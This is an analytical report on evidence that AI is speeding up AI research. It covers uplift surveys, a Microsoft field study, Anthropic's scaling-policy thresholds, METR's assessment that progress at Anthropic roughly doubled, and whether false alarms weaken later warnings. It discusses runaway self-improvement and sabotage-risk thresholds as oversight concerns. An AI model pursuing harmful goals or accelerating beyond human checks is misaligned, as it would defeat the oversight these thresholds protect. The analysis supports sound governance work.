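A trial and a survey can also disagree because they measure different kinds of uplift. METR (2026) distinguishes three. Uplift on old tasks is how much faster AI makes the work people would have done without it. Uplift on new tasks is how much longer their current work would have taken without AI. Uplift in value is how much more valuable AI makes their total output.

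METR gives the example of an engineer who splits an eight-hour day equally between writing documents and writing pull requests, which are proposed changes to a project's code. AI speeds up only the pull requests. The value of the day's work is the square root of the product of the number of documents and the number of pull requests, so producing a lot of one cannot fully make up for neglecting the other.

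| Effect of AI on pull requests | Uplift on old tasks | Uplift in value | Uplift on new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twice as fast | 1.33 | 1.41 | 1.50 |
| Five times as fast | 1.67 | 2.24 | 3.00 |

The first measure is too low because it ignores the benefit of switching to tasks where AI helps most. The last is too high because it fully counts "Cadillac tasks", METR's term for work that would not have been worth doing by hand. In Anthropic's study of its own staff's use of Claude, 8.6% of coding tasks were small fixes that people would typically have put off.

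The order of the three measures depends on people knowing where AI helps and dividing their time accordingly. If they misjudge where it helps, as the developers in 2025 did, they may spend more time on tasks that AI does badly, and the order can reverse.

These definitions explain some of the gap between surveys and trials, but not the gap in the 2025 trial. The developers in that trial misjudged AI's effect on the same kind of work that the trial timed, and they had little opportunity to switch to new tasks.

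The difference is probably larger now that AI can complete projects that people would otherwise never have started. METR (2026) analyzed how seven of its technical staff used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, in January 2026. Claude Code cut the time needed for the tasks they used it on by factors of 1.5 to 13. The analyst considered these figures a soft upper bound and thought the true productivity gain was substantially lower.

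### What people report when asked about value

In a May 2026 survey, METR tried to separate speed from value. The 349 respondents included software engineers, researchers, academics and company founders. The median respondent reported working 3 times as fast with AI, but the median multipliers for value were between 1.4 and 2, depending on the question's wording. With one wording, the median was 1.3 for March 2025 and 2 for March 2026, and the median forecast for March 2027 was 2.5.

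The apparent steady growth rests on three figures that the same people gave on the same occasion, the first from memory and the last as a forecast. The March 2025 figure is also close to what the developers in the first trial expected at that time, when their measured uplift was below 1. The respondents were mostly different people from those developers and did different work, so their memory could still be accurate, but it can't serve as independent confirmation.

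Only about 2% of the people METR emailed took the survey, and those who did may have had unusually strong views. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains of any group. They may have been more realistic because they knew about the 2025 trial, they may have overcorrected, or they may do work that AI helps with less. METR leaned weakly towards the first explanation.

The largest claims held up poorly. Seven respondents reported a gain in value of 10 times or more on at least two questions. METR could examine public work by two of them and was confident that both had overstated their gains. Another seemed to have AI agents doing an impressive amount of work, though METR suspected that the gain was more in quantity than in value.

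METR also asked what people would give up to keep their AI tools. The median answer was 29% of a month's salary for a month of access, which would be consistent with AI being very useful to them. But an AI model estimated the salaries, some people offered more than their entire pay, and most of the benefit of an employee's extra output goes to the employer.

AI companies could run better surveys than this one. METR recommends asking about value instead of speed, and asking managers or people who study productivity instead of only the workers themselves. It also suggests taking away some respondents' AI access for a month, so that the question about giving up AI is no longer hypothetical. The company would lose some output, but it would learn what people would give up when the choice has consequences.

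### A field study at Microsoft

Company records avoid the problem of people misjudging their own speed. Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva (2026), in *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents*, studied tens of thousands of Microsoft engineers after the company began offering two coding agents, Claude Code and GitHub's Copilot CLI. They selected active engineers who were using either tool in the second week of January, then used the output of colleagues who never used the tools to estimate how many pull requests the selected engineers would have merged without them.

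The adopters merged 24% more, with a 95% interval of 14.5% to 33.7%. The increase was 29% in February and 20% in March and April, a difference that could be due to chance. The researchers also repeated the analysis with a made-up start date in October 2025, before the rollout, and found no effect, which makes it less likely that the method itself produced the increase.

The engineers chose whether to use the tools, so something else about the adopters may have changed at the same time. The study also compared each engineer's own weeks and found that engineers merged 50% more pull requests in weeks when they used an agent on at least five days than in weeks when they did not use one. But an engineer with a lot of straightforward coding to do may both use the agent more and merge more, so this comparison does not show how much of the increase the agent caused. Pull requests are also an imperfect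 measure, because people can split the same work into more of them. The researchers work for Microsoft, which sells AI tools and owns GitHub.

However, the 24% figure understates the total effect of AI. Microsoft's engineers had already been using older AI tools for years, so the study measures only what the new agents added.

The result makes it hard to argue that the 2025 slowdown still describes ordinary software work, but it does not confirm the much larger gains that Anthropic's staff report. Those gains could be real, since Anthropic's work and models are different, or they could appear larger because staff were asked how productive they feel, while the study counted merged changes. Repeating the study at Anthropic would be difficult because it needs a group of engineers who don't use AI agents, so widespread adoption weakens this method too.

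### Sixteen employees and a safety threshold

In February 2026, Anthropic had to decide whether Claude Opus 4.6 had crossed a threshold in its safety policy, which a model reaches once it can do the whole job of a junior Anthropic researcher who works only remotely. If it had, Anthropic would have to argue in detail that it had made the risks from a model pursuing harmful goals acceptably low. Automated tests could no longer settle the question, because Opus 4.6 had surpassed most of the levels that Anthropic had used to rule the threshold out. In one test with an experimental setup, it made code run 427 times faster, exceeding the 300-fold speedup that Anthropic equates with about 40 hours of expert work.

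Anthropic therefore relied mainly on a survey of 16 technical staff. It asked them whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given better tools and software around the model. Eleven thought this unlikely, three thought it likely, and two thought it was already possible. Several of the last five had given other answers that seemed inconsistent with this, so Anthropic contacted all five. It concluded that they had either been thinking of a different threshold or become more pessimistic on reflection, and reported the final count as 0 out of 16.

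Anthropic did not treat the result as decisive. It described the model as in a "gray zone" and decided to publish a sabotage risk report as if the model might have crossed the threshold. But Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), from the same month, rated the risk from automated R&D "very low" and described the model as far from able to fully automate research in key fields.

METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) examined this reasoning and found that the survey provided little evidence about the level of risk. The lowest available answer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%, so the result would have been the same whether all 16 people put the chance at 40% or at 1%.

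Anthropic also followed up only with the people whose answers implied more risk, not with the 11 whose answers implied less, so it could correct mistakes in only one direction. METR had no reason to think the company had pressed anyone hard to change their answer, but it saw only summaries of the conversations. One of the five never directly answered the original question, and METR objected to Anthropic counting this as a no. METR also thought the survey's wording might have encouraged lower estimates, since it asked about capabilities "that we don't expect to see" within three months.

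METR cited its 2025 trial as a reason to doubt that Anthropic's staff could judge Opus 4.6 accurately. Developers in that trial overestimated AI's effect on their speed, so it does not suggest that the staff underestimated the model. If the staff also tended to overrate AI, their doubts about Opus 4.6 would be more reassuring. But the trial tested whether developers could judge if AI had sped up a familiar task, not whether they could judge what a new model could do with three more months of improvements to its tools.

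The same 16 people estimated that Opus 4.6 raised their productivity by 30% to 700%, with a median of 100%. Their jobs differed, and Anthropic had deliberately included people who were not heavy users of AI, so some of this range may reflect real differences in how much the model helped. With so few respondents, a different 16 could easily have given a quite different median.

METR also raised a more basic problem. The survey asked about full automation, but AI could greatly accelerate progress before reaching it, so even a confident and correct "no" to Anthropic's question would not have ruled out such acceleration.

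METR still agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low. It based this on its own tests and on the absence of credible reports, after months of public use, that the model had automated any important field of research. Evidence from public use can help check a past release decision, but it arrives too late to inform that decision. For future surveys, METR recommended a larger sample, neutral wording and an option for probabilities below 1%. It also wanted Anthropic to report measures that might give earlier warning, such as the efficiency of its algorithms and its spending on different research inputs.

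According to a news report carried by Webull, Anthropic had become less confident by August that AI had not yet doubled the speed of its research, because its most concrete tests no longer detected improvements in its models. METR's November assessment implies that progress at Anthropic had already begun to accelerate when the 16 employees answered the survey. Even if they were right that Opus 4.6 could not replace a junior researcher, Anthropic could not have learned from that result whether its research was speeding up.

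## Later milestones: a doubling of overall progress

A government that distrusts code counts and surveys could wait until AI has doubled the overall pace of progress. Anthropic already uses this milestone as a trigger. The company came close to it in 2026 and may have passed it, but even people who had seen its internal data were unsure.

### What counts as a doubling

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version in force since July 8, gives two ways to reach its threshold for automated AI R&D. One is full automation, where Anthropic's models could "fully substitute for our entire set of Research Scientists and Research Engineers" at no more than about five times the cost. The other is "dramatic acceleration", which has two conditions:

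1. Anthropic must "observe or expect double the rate of progress in AI aggregate capabilities". The comparison is with "the fastest rate of extended progress we've observed", and also with "the rate we'd expect", when AI is not contributing significantly to AI R&D. "Extended" means over at least three generations of models.
2. It must be "plausible that this doubling is substantially attributable" to AI doing research or engineering, and not to other factors such as more staff or computing power. Continuing the trend must also seem "likely to lead to even greater acceleration".

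Doubling the rate of progress means making two ordinary years of progress in one. In Anthropic's example, computing power grows threefold in an ordinary year and algorithms become three times as efficient, for a combined gain of 9 times. A year at the doubled rate would bring a gain of about 81 times. If computing power still grew only threefold, algorithms would have to become 27 times as efficient, which would ordinarily take three years.

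The February 2026 version of the policy was less clear. It described AI that could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Anthropic (2026) explained in April that readers could take this to mean doubling either the rate of progress in aggregate capabilities or researchers' productivity. Version 3.1 made clear that Anthropic meant aggregate capabilities. By Greenblatt's rule, doubling researchers' productivity would speed up overall progress by only about 1.3 times, so AI would reach a threshold based on productivity much earlier.

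Whether progress has doubled also depends on the baseline. According to Epoch AI, progress accelerated by 90% in April 2024 compared with the years before, even though AI wrote hardly any of Anthropic's code at the time. A trigger based only on a doubling of pace would have nearly produced a false alarm. The July policy guards against this because it takes into account the cause of the acceleration and compares new progress with the fastest earlier rate.

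Anthropic can also act before a doubling happens, because expecting one is enough. This gives the company some extra lead time, but outsiders can't check an expectation as they might a measurement. Anthropic adds that setting earlier or more measurable thresholds that call for less demanding protections may be sensible.

### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework sets two levels for AI self-improvement, one below a doubling of overall progress and one above it. A model reaches the "High" level if it helps as much as giving every researcher a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant. It reaches the "Critical" level if it is a superhuman research scientist, or if it produces a new generation of models in a fifth of the time this took in 2024 and sustains that pace for several months.

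The "Critical" level therefore requires a response only after progress has sped up fivefold. By Greenblatt's rule, researchers would have to work about 34 times as fast to speed up progress that much, compared with about 5 times as fast to double it. The evidence for acceleration would be much stronger by then, but a generation of models might take only about a month.

The 2025 versions of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework had two thresholds for machine-learning research. AI reaches the first if it speeds up AI progress substantially beyond historical rates, and the second if it can fully automate the work of any Google team that improves AI, at a comparable cost. The first is similar to Anthropic's doubling but has no number, so two people could agree that progress was 1.5 times as fast and still disagree about whether Google had crossed it.

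OpenAI measures its progress against different goals. Its *Research acceleration* (September 2026) announced an automated "research intern", a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The company aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. It expects overall progress to speed up less than its counts of code and experiments, because research has many potential bottlenecks.

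An agent that can do a task that takes days may not do such tasks reliably. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reported in November that OpenAI's agents completed 46% of the delegated research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. The ratios that Naam calculated from company data imply that agents reach 80% success only on tasks of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. A company could therefore announce an automated intern that met its own definition while its agents still failed at most of an intern's longer assignments.

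### The August report

In an August 2026 risk report, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled the pace. SiliconANGLE reported that the company was "less confident in this assessment" than before. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising* (2026) reported that the company also had an internal model, "Model 2", that appeared more powerful than Mythos and that it did not plan to release.

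The private version of the report that METR received was less reassuring. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate of the speedup was just below 2. The company thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speedup of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

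These estimates are all too imprecise to distinguish a speedup of 1.97 from one of 2. But because the trigger is set at 2, a reader of the public version could reasonably conclude that it had not been met, while a reader of the private version would have thought the chance that it had was close to even.

### METR's assessment

METR then studied the company in more detail. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, from August 12 to October 29. They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staffing and AI use. They did not ask to try the unreleased models, and Anthropic did not offer access. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work.

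The published part of the case relies mainly on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR compared the index's growth since October 2025 with its growth between March 2024 and October 2025.

| Estimate | Recent rate compared with the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| Main analysis | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other reasonable choices of method | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| With models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
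| Overall judgment, including unpublished evidence | About 2 times, but 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |

The 95% interval makes the main estimate look more certain than it is, because it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of which models to include or how to treat the difficulty of the benchmark tasks. Changing the assumption about difficulty gives the range from 1.1 to 2.9, and according to Brinsa, METR found that most of the alternative assumptions fit the data about equally well.

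METR gives two possible explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. The analysis of Anthropic's models alone may have understated how capable its earlier models were, in which case the company has accelerated by a factor of less than 1.9. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

Adding unreleased models made the acceleration clearer. Mowshowitz notes that someone looking only at public models could argue that there was a jump at Mythos Preview but otherwise no change in pace. Including the internal models makes that argument much harder to defend. It also raised the estimate from about 1.7, in an earlier Anthropic document, to about 1.9. Outsiders relying on public releases would have had weaker evidence of acceleration than Anthropic did.

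METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, but called this substantially uncertain. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It also judged that causes other than AI had probably played a large role in late 2025, when the acceleration began. One researcher at Anthropic said that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they now try far more ideas, but another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

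### Has Anthropic crossed its threshold?

Cotra reads METR's findings as showing that Anthropic has already crossed its threshold for dramatic acceleration. Progress has roughly doubled and AI is plausibly the main reason, so both of the threshold's conditions seem to hold.

A stricter reading gives a different answer, because the policy also compares the current rate with the rate Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI. Suppose progress is twice as fast as before, AI accounts for 80% of the increase, and the other 20% would have happened anyway. Without AI, progress would be 1.2 times as fast as before, so AI has multiplied the rate by about 1.7 (2 divided by 1.2), which is less than a doubling. For AI to double the rate with the other factors unchanged, total progress would have to be 2.4 times as fast as before.

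METR listed an unusually slow period before October 2025 as one reason its estimate might be too high. A doubling is measured against the fastest earlier rate, so if Anthropic had sustained a faster pace over some other three generations of models, progress would have to speed up more to qualify.

But the policy counts an expected doubling. Anthropic stated in its securities filing in early November that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. If the company expects AI to double its pace soon, it has arguably met the first condition already. Because it wrote "may", however, it can still say that it considers a doubling possible but doesn't yet expect one.

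A second METR document, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on November 5, put the possible crossing even earlier. It agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models as of July 15 were low, but found it plausible that these models had already crossed the company's "early warning threshold". A doubling comes late in the sequence of automation milestones, but before the harms that Anthropic wants to prevent.

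If METR is right about July, the public learned of the possible crossing 16 weeks later. At twice the earlier pace, Anthropic would have made about as much progress in those 16 weeks as it used to make in 32. The delay would have been longer without METR's unusual access, since the risk report published in August said the speedup was below 2.

### The redactions, and how METR could be wrong

Outsiders can't properly check METR's conclusion. METR was free to share its main findings, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. The company said the details were confidential and could help its competitors move faster. The redactions covered important intermediate measurements, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. These are among the data that could best distinguish a plateau from compounding growth.

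Mowshowitz infers that the unpublished case is stronger than the published one. METR's staff had seen more evidence than their readers, but they reported that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both they and Anthropic's researchers were significantly uncertain about it. The METR team was not unanimous. According to Brinsa, Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who oversees its scaling policy, wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own but that it was "hard to say exactly how much" AI was speeding up research. McCandlish acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

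METR disclosed reasons for caution about its independence. One team member had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. METR also noted that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access to companies. Partway through the study, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety.

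According to Bot Mutiny, METR said its estimate of the acceleration could be too low if AI is closer to automating research than it appears, or too high if factors other than AI contributed more than METR thinks or the earlier period was unusually slow. Anthropic's benchmarks are also increasingly saturated, meaning the best models score so highly that further improvement hardly shows.

The index is also limited in what it measures. AP (2026) summarised the finding as Anthropic developing its AI systems around twice as fast as a year earlier. METR's claim applies only to well-specified tasks, and METR considers the connection with broader real-world capability uncertain. If AI is improving quickly at tasks with clear answers but slowly at choosing research directions, the index could double its pace while the most important bottleneck remained.

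This uncertainty makes the milestone weaker evidence of runaway acceleration. In the earlier invented example, a sustained doubling had a likelihood ratio of 10 and raised the probability of runaway acceleration from 20% to 71%, but that calculation assumed that everyone would know when a doubling had happened. If an assessment instead reports a doubling 80% of the time when there is one and 10% of the time when there isn't, it would report one in 66% of runaway futures and about 16% of the others. The likelihood ratio falls to about 4, and the report raises the probability from 20% to only 51%. False reports have a large effect here because most futures without runaway acceleration don't include a real doubling.

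### How much time a doubling would leave

A trigger set at a doubling may leave no lead time before runaway acceleration. If AI has doubled the pace of progress and the pace is still rising because AI keeps getting better, runaway acceleration has already begun. Governments and companies then have only the time left before progress becomes too fast for them to respond.

Cotra argues that the warning time after this milestone could be short. If the acceleration compounds, Cotra's simplest extrapolation, a naive one by Cotra's own account, reaches superintelligence in under a year. Nobody knows how long the next doubling of the pace will take or whether later doublings will be quicker, and the extrapolation depends on both.

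The table uses invented inputs to show how long progress would take to speed up from 2 times its original pace to 16 times, which is three more doublings.

| Each doubling of the pace takes | Total if the next doubling takes 6 months | Total if the next doubling takes 12 months |
|---|---|---|
| Half as long as the one before | 10.5 months | 21 months |
| 80% as long as the one before | 15 months | 29 months |
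| As long as the one before | 18 months | 36 months |
| 1.5 times as long as the one before | 28.5 months | 57 months |

Within each column, the first doubling takes the same time in every row, so a government that waited for it to finish before responding would still not know which row it was in. In the fastest case, it would also have used up 6 of the 10.5 months. A project that takes two years would finish too late in four of the eight cases.

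Other extrapolations use the share of research that Claude leads. According to Mowshowitz, Todd extended Anthropic's data and found that Claude would be leading the company's research by mid-2027 and could plausibly be close to automating it fully by the end of that year. The published figures are too limited to date these milestones precisely. Claude's share rose from about 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. A straight line through these two points reaches 50% in February 2027 and 100% a year later, while an S-shaped curve reaches 50% in October 2026 and 90% by about February 2027.

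The AI Futures Project's *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, also has a short interval between late milestones. In the scenario, AI surpasses the best human programmers in March 2027 and becomes superintelligent nine months later, in December. Mowshowitz thinks, based on METR's findings, that real progress is several months ahead of this schedule.

Naam uses the same scenario to argue that forecasters expect too much. At an 80% success rate, the tasks in the original *AI 2027* forecast are 111 times as long as those comparable models complete inside OpenAI, and 114 times as long as those they complete inside Google. Naam also considers the reply that Anthropic may be far ahead of the other two companies, which is hard to assess without comparable data from Anthropic. Mowshowitz and Naam could both be right, because an index of well-specified tasks can rise quickly while AI remains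 unreliable at ordinary research work.

People still do much of the most important work at Anthropic. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the central parts of model training on its own, although researchers described "signs of life" suggesting that this could change soon. If it doesn't change, the pace of progress might settle at about double. dprkay notes that a new model takes a while to affect research, so the models released just after Mythos Preview may show little of the benefit from using it internally.

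The case for a short interval is stronger if no bottleneck prevents further acceleration. Lorica reports that METR found no obvious one for the next year. This judgment deserves some weight because METR's staff had access to internal data. But Anthropic redacted the analysis of individual bottlenecks, and people may not recognise a bottleneck until they reach it.

### What earlier signals had suggested

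Researchers can also use METR's estimate to check how well earlier signals anticipated a doubling at one company. The check can't yet cover runaway acceleration, since nobody knows whether that will follow.

METR's first trial, in which AI slowed experienced developers down by 19%, ran from February to June 2025, ending about four months before the acceleration that METR dates from October. The result may have been accurate for the models of early 2025 but a poor guide to the following year, because models improved so quickly. It might even have remained accurate in late 2025, since METR thinks that factors other than AI contributed heavily to the acceleration at first.

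The second trial overlapped with the start of the acceleration but gave little warning of it, because so many developers had refused to work without AI. METR (2026) said in February that developers were probably getting a larger speedup than in early 2025, but it based this on conversations with participants, not on the measured result. These informal accounts seem to have been a better guide than the trial.

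Several expert assessments in the first half of 2026 were also cautious. In April, Redwood Research thought it very unlikely that AI was helping Anthropic's employees as much as working 4 times as fast at everything would. In spring, Todd thought it was too early to tell whether progress had begun to accelerate. Benchmarks, revenue, researchers' productivity and the price of computing showed some signs of acceleration, but Todd found an alternative explanation for most of them. According to METR's later dating, the faster pace had already lasted about six months by then.

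Todd's caution was reasonable, because the later internal models that helped distinguish a jump from a lasting change were not yet available. Analyzing the old data more carefully would not have helped much.

In June, METR (2026) tested Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks. The model solved some that no public model METR had tested could solve, and METR couldn't find the upper limit of its abilities with these tasks, but METR thought the results were consistent with a "roughly on-trend" advance. This doesn't contradict METR's November finding, because the trend itself may already have become steeper. But a government that checked each release only for surprises could miss an acceleration if forecasters already expected the faster pace.

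The November findings also support METR's (2026) criticism in May that Anthropic's February risk report overlooked large accelerations before full automation. METR added that if it had relied only on the report's evidence, it would probably have disagreed that the risk was very low.

Some of the weaker signals correctly suggested that progress was accelerating. In March, Anthropic's staff reported large productivity gains, and in June, Anthropic took the eightfold rise in code per engineer as a sign of acceleration. In July, METR published Kwa's calculations, which suggested that overall progress could double within about a year, though some of his colleagues disputed them. In November, METR estimated that the doubling had happened by October.

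This success doesn't show that such signals are reliable. Staff surveys and code counts would probably have risen in the same way if progress had stayed 1.3 times as fast, and METR would not have been surprised by a speedup that small. To estimate how often these signals raise false alarms, researchers would also need cases where the signals appeared but progress didn't double. Anthropic's data provide one case, and its result is still uncertain.

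If METR's central estimate is correct, most forecasts made before the acceleration were too low. Mowshowitz reports that Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, and that METR's own team had not expected substantial acceleration. With total progress at 2 times the old rate and AI responsible for 80% of the increase, AI's contribution would be a speedup of about 1.7 times. That is well above Greenblatt's range, although METR would not be surprised by an overall speedup as low as 1.3 times, which is the top of that range.

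The 2025 pilot survey by METR and the Forecasting Research Institute is harder to score. The median expert gave a 20% chance, and the median superforecaster 8%, that the pace of progress would triple before 2029, so a doubling would not meet the condition. But the survey's baseline was 2018 to 2024, and progress had probably sped up before METR's baseline period began or soon afterwards. Combining Epoch AI's 90% acceleration with METR's factor of 1.9 would make progress about 3.6 times as fast as before 2024, but the figures aren't directly comparable, because Epoch AI studied the whole industry, METR studied one company, and the survey asked about effective compute instead of benchmark scores. The question doesn't resolve for another two years, but a tripling now looks considerably more likely than most of the forecasters thought in 2025.

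## Credibility: whether false alarms weaken later warnings

If a government acts on an early milestone and runaway acceleration doesn't follow, people may take the next warning less seriously, even if that one is right. This argument has three premises:

1. Early triggers often fire without runaway acceleration following.
2. People notice that nothing followed.
3. They then discount the next warning.

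The first premise is probably true. In the invented example, modest coding uplift raises the government's estimate only from 20% to 22%. A trigger set at this milestone would therefore have a 78% chance of being a false alarm, compared with 53% for AI leading most research and 29% for a sustained doubling of progress.

The other two premises concern how people behave, and there have been too few AI warnings to test them. Tornado warnings provide much better data because American forecasters have issued them for decades. About 75% are false alarms, which is close to the invented figure for coding uplift.

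### Tornado warnings

Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, tested whether false alarms increased tornado deaths and injuries in the United States from 1986 to 2004. They compared areas by false-alarm ratio, the share of warnings not followed by a tornado. Other things being equal, a tornado was expected to kill 12–29% more people and injure 14–32% more where the ratio was one standard deviation higher. However, casualty figures don't show whether the victims had ignored a warning.

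In *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015) interviewed 804 people by telephone within weeks of 17 weather events between 2008 and 2010 and asked what they had done. They estimated that a county false-alarm ratio ten percentage points higher lowered the odds of taking any protective action by about 18%, and the odds of sheltering, as opposed to doing nothing, by about 39%.

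These results support the third premise, but the same interviews undermine the second. About 65% of respondents rated the frequency of false alarms in their area at 1 or 2 out of 10, although the true ratio in most areas was above 50%. The true ratio did not predict people's impression of it, and their impression did not predict whether they acted. People seem unlikely to discount warnings because of false alarms they hadn't noticed. Repeated false alarms might change habits without changing what people tell interviewers, or counties with high ratios might differ in some other way. The response rate was 11%, and Trainor and colleagues urged significant caution in interpreting the link.

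Later surveys did not find this effect. *Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019) reports a 2016 survey of about 4,160 adults in twelve southeastern states. On average, they estimated their local false-alarm ratio at 39%, while the actual average for their counties was about 87%. Again, people's estimates did not correlate with the true ratio. This time, the true ratio also did not predict whether people had taken protective action. People who believed false alarms were more common were slightly more likely to have acted, the opposite of what the third premise implies.

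Respondents also felt more relief and gratitude after a false alarm than during a warning, and no more anger. About 58% agreed that a false alarm would make them more likely to listen to future warnings and follow directions, while 38% agreed that they would second-guess future warnings. But people may not behave as they predict. The lack of an effect is also weaker evidence than the large sample suggests, because about 30% of participants lived in counties where every warning in the previous five years had been false. Few counties had low false alarm ratios for comparison, so a real effect would have been hard to detect.

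Some people who don't take shelter may still believe the warning. For *Rethinking Warning Compliance and Complacency*, Demuth, Vickery and colleagues (2022) interviewed 23 survivors of two tornadoes that killed 16 people in Georgia in 2017. The survivors had followed the threat closely and tried to manage it, but many had nowhere safe to go. The sample is small and leaves out the people who died, who may have behaved differently.

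The effect seems clearer among people who work with alarms and quickly learn which ones are false. According to research cited in *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation*, frequent false alarms can lower operators' trust in a system and slow their responses. But the evidence is mixed even for this effect. *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?* cites driving-simulator studies in which people complied about equally often at different false-alarm rates.

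False alarms therefore probably weaken later warnings, but nobody knows by how much with any confidence. For tornadoes, the effect doesn't seem to depend on people keeping count of failed warnings.

### How AI warnings differ

The average participant in the 2016 surveys lived in a county with about 13 tornado warnings in five years. Major warnings about AI are much rarer, so nobody can calculate a meaningful false-alarm ratio for them, and one memorable case may shape opinion for years. People are also more likely to hear that an AI warning failed, because journalists and critics readily remind them of failed predictions, whereas the US National Weather Service has no system for telling the public that a tornado warning was false.

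An AI warning is much harder to prove false than a tornado warning. A tornado warning covers a stated area and period, so forecasters can check whether a tornado touched down there in that time. If a government responds to a coding milestone and nothing dramatic happens for two years, runaway acceleration could still begin in the third. The response might also have prevented it, since pausing a training run could stop an acceleration, whereas sheltering from a tornado doesn't stop the tornado. If no acceleration followed a pause, observers couldn't tell from that alone whether the pause had been necessary.

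The National Weather Service also has no financial interest in tornadoes, whereas most warnings about automated AI research either come from companies that sell AI or rely on data those companies control.

### GPT-2 and the 90% prediction

The best-known AI warning that people later called premature concerned GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI announced in February 2019. OpenAI withheld the trained model, citing "concerns about malicious applications of the technology" (quoted in Shibuya 2022, *GPT-2*). It instead released a version about a twelfth of the size and called this "an experiment in responsible disclosure".

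OpenAI then released larger versions in stages. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), the company's report on the process, says the gaps between releases allowed time to study risks and benefits. In August, OpenAI planned to release the full model within a few months, unless its partners' findings or misuse of the half-sized version changed its mind. When it released the full model in November, OpenAI reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far".

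This doesn't settle whether the concern was justified. OpenAI had not said that misuse was certain, and for most of those nine months the public had only the smaller versions. The company acknowledged that it could not know of every threat, and it thought misuse would become more likely as generated text became more reliable and coherent. But it had given no probability or date, so it was unclear what would have proved the warning wrong.

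Much of the damage to OpenAI's credibility came before anyone could have known whether the warning was a false alarm. Howard (2019) wrote in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2*, a day or so after OpenAI announced GPT-2, that the reaction from academic language researchers was largely negative. Some claimed that the model was nothing special and that OpenAI had no reason to withhold it except to generate media attention. They objected to the company's motives and presentation.

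Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI, told MIT Technology Review that he applauded the gradual release of GPT-2 but questioned "whether all the fanfare was warranted". Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, defended the approach as practice, arguing that the field would need historical examples of how to handle high-stakes research and had to create them. By that standard, the staged release could succeed even if GPT-2 was harmless. Nobody has measured whether the staged release made people more sceptical of later warnings.

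A forecast about an automation milestone can fail and still be useful. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) marks as missed the prediction by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that AI would write 90% of code by 2025. By September 2026, Claude was writing more than 90% of the code at Anthropic. The ledger is right to hold people to their dates, but concluding from the miss that AI would not automate coding would have been a worse mistake than Amodei's.

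By August 2026, five of the ledger's forecasts had been settled, and only the prediction that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad had come true. The site is anonymous and deliberately collects the loudest predictions, so this record is weak evidence about AI forecasts in general, though it may better reflect the forecasts the public remembers.

### Suspicion of motive

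People can distrust a warning because earlier ones failed or because they suspect the person giving it. Critics of Anthropic in 2026 have mostly given the second reason.

In June, Anthropic warned that AI might soon build its own successors and called for the option of a coordinated slowdown. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Anthropic warns AI may soon begin recursive self-improvement*, pointed out that the company had confidentially filed to go public only days earlier and had recently raised money at a valuation close to $1 trillion. "I don't think it's a genuine call to slow down," said Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, who thought Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wanted to keep going at full speed. Two months before the warning, Anthropic had declined to release Mythos Preview publicly because it was too good at finding software vulnerabilities. To sceptics,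 both announcements could look like advertising for a powerful product.

METR's November finding that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled drew the same suspicion. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, juxtaposes the redactions in METR's assessment with Anthropic's share sale that same week, which sought a valuation of $1.4 trillion. Salvaggio says that METR has close ties to the industry and that Anthropic commissioned the assessment, though METR took no payment for it. According to Brinsa, METR conceded that the redactions left readers relying on its judgment "much more than would be ideal".

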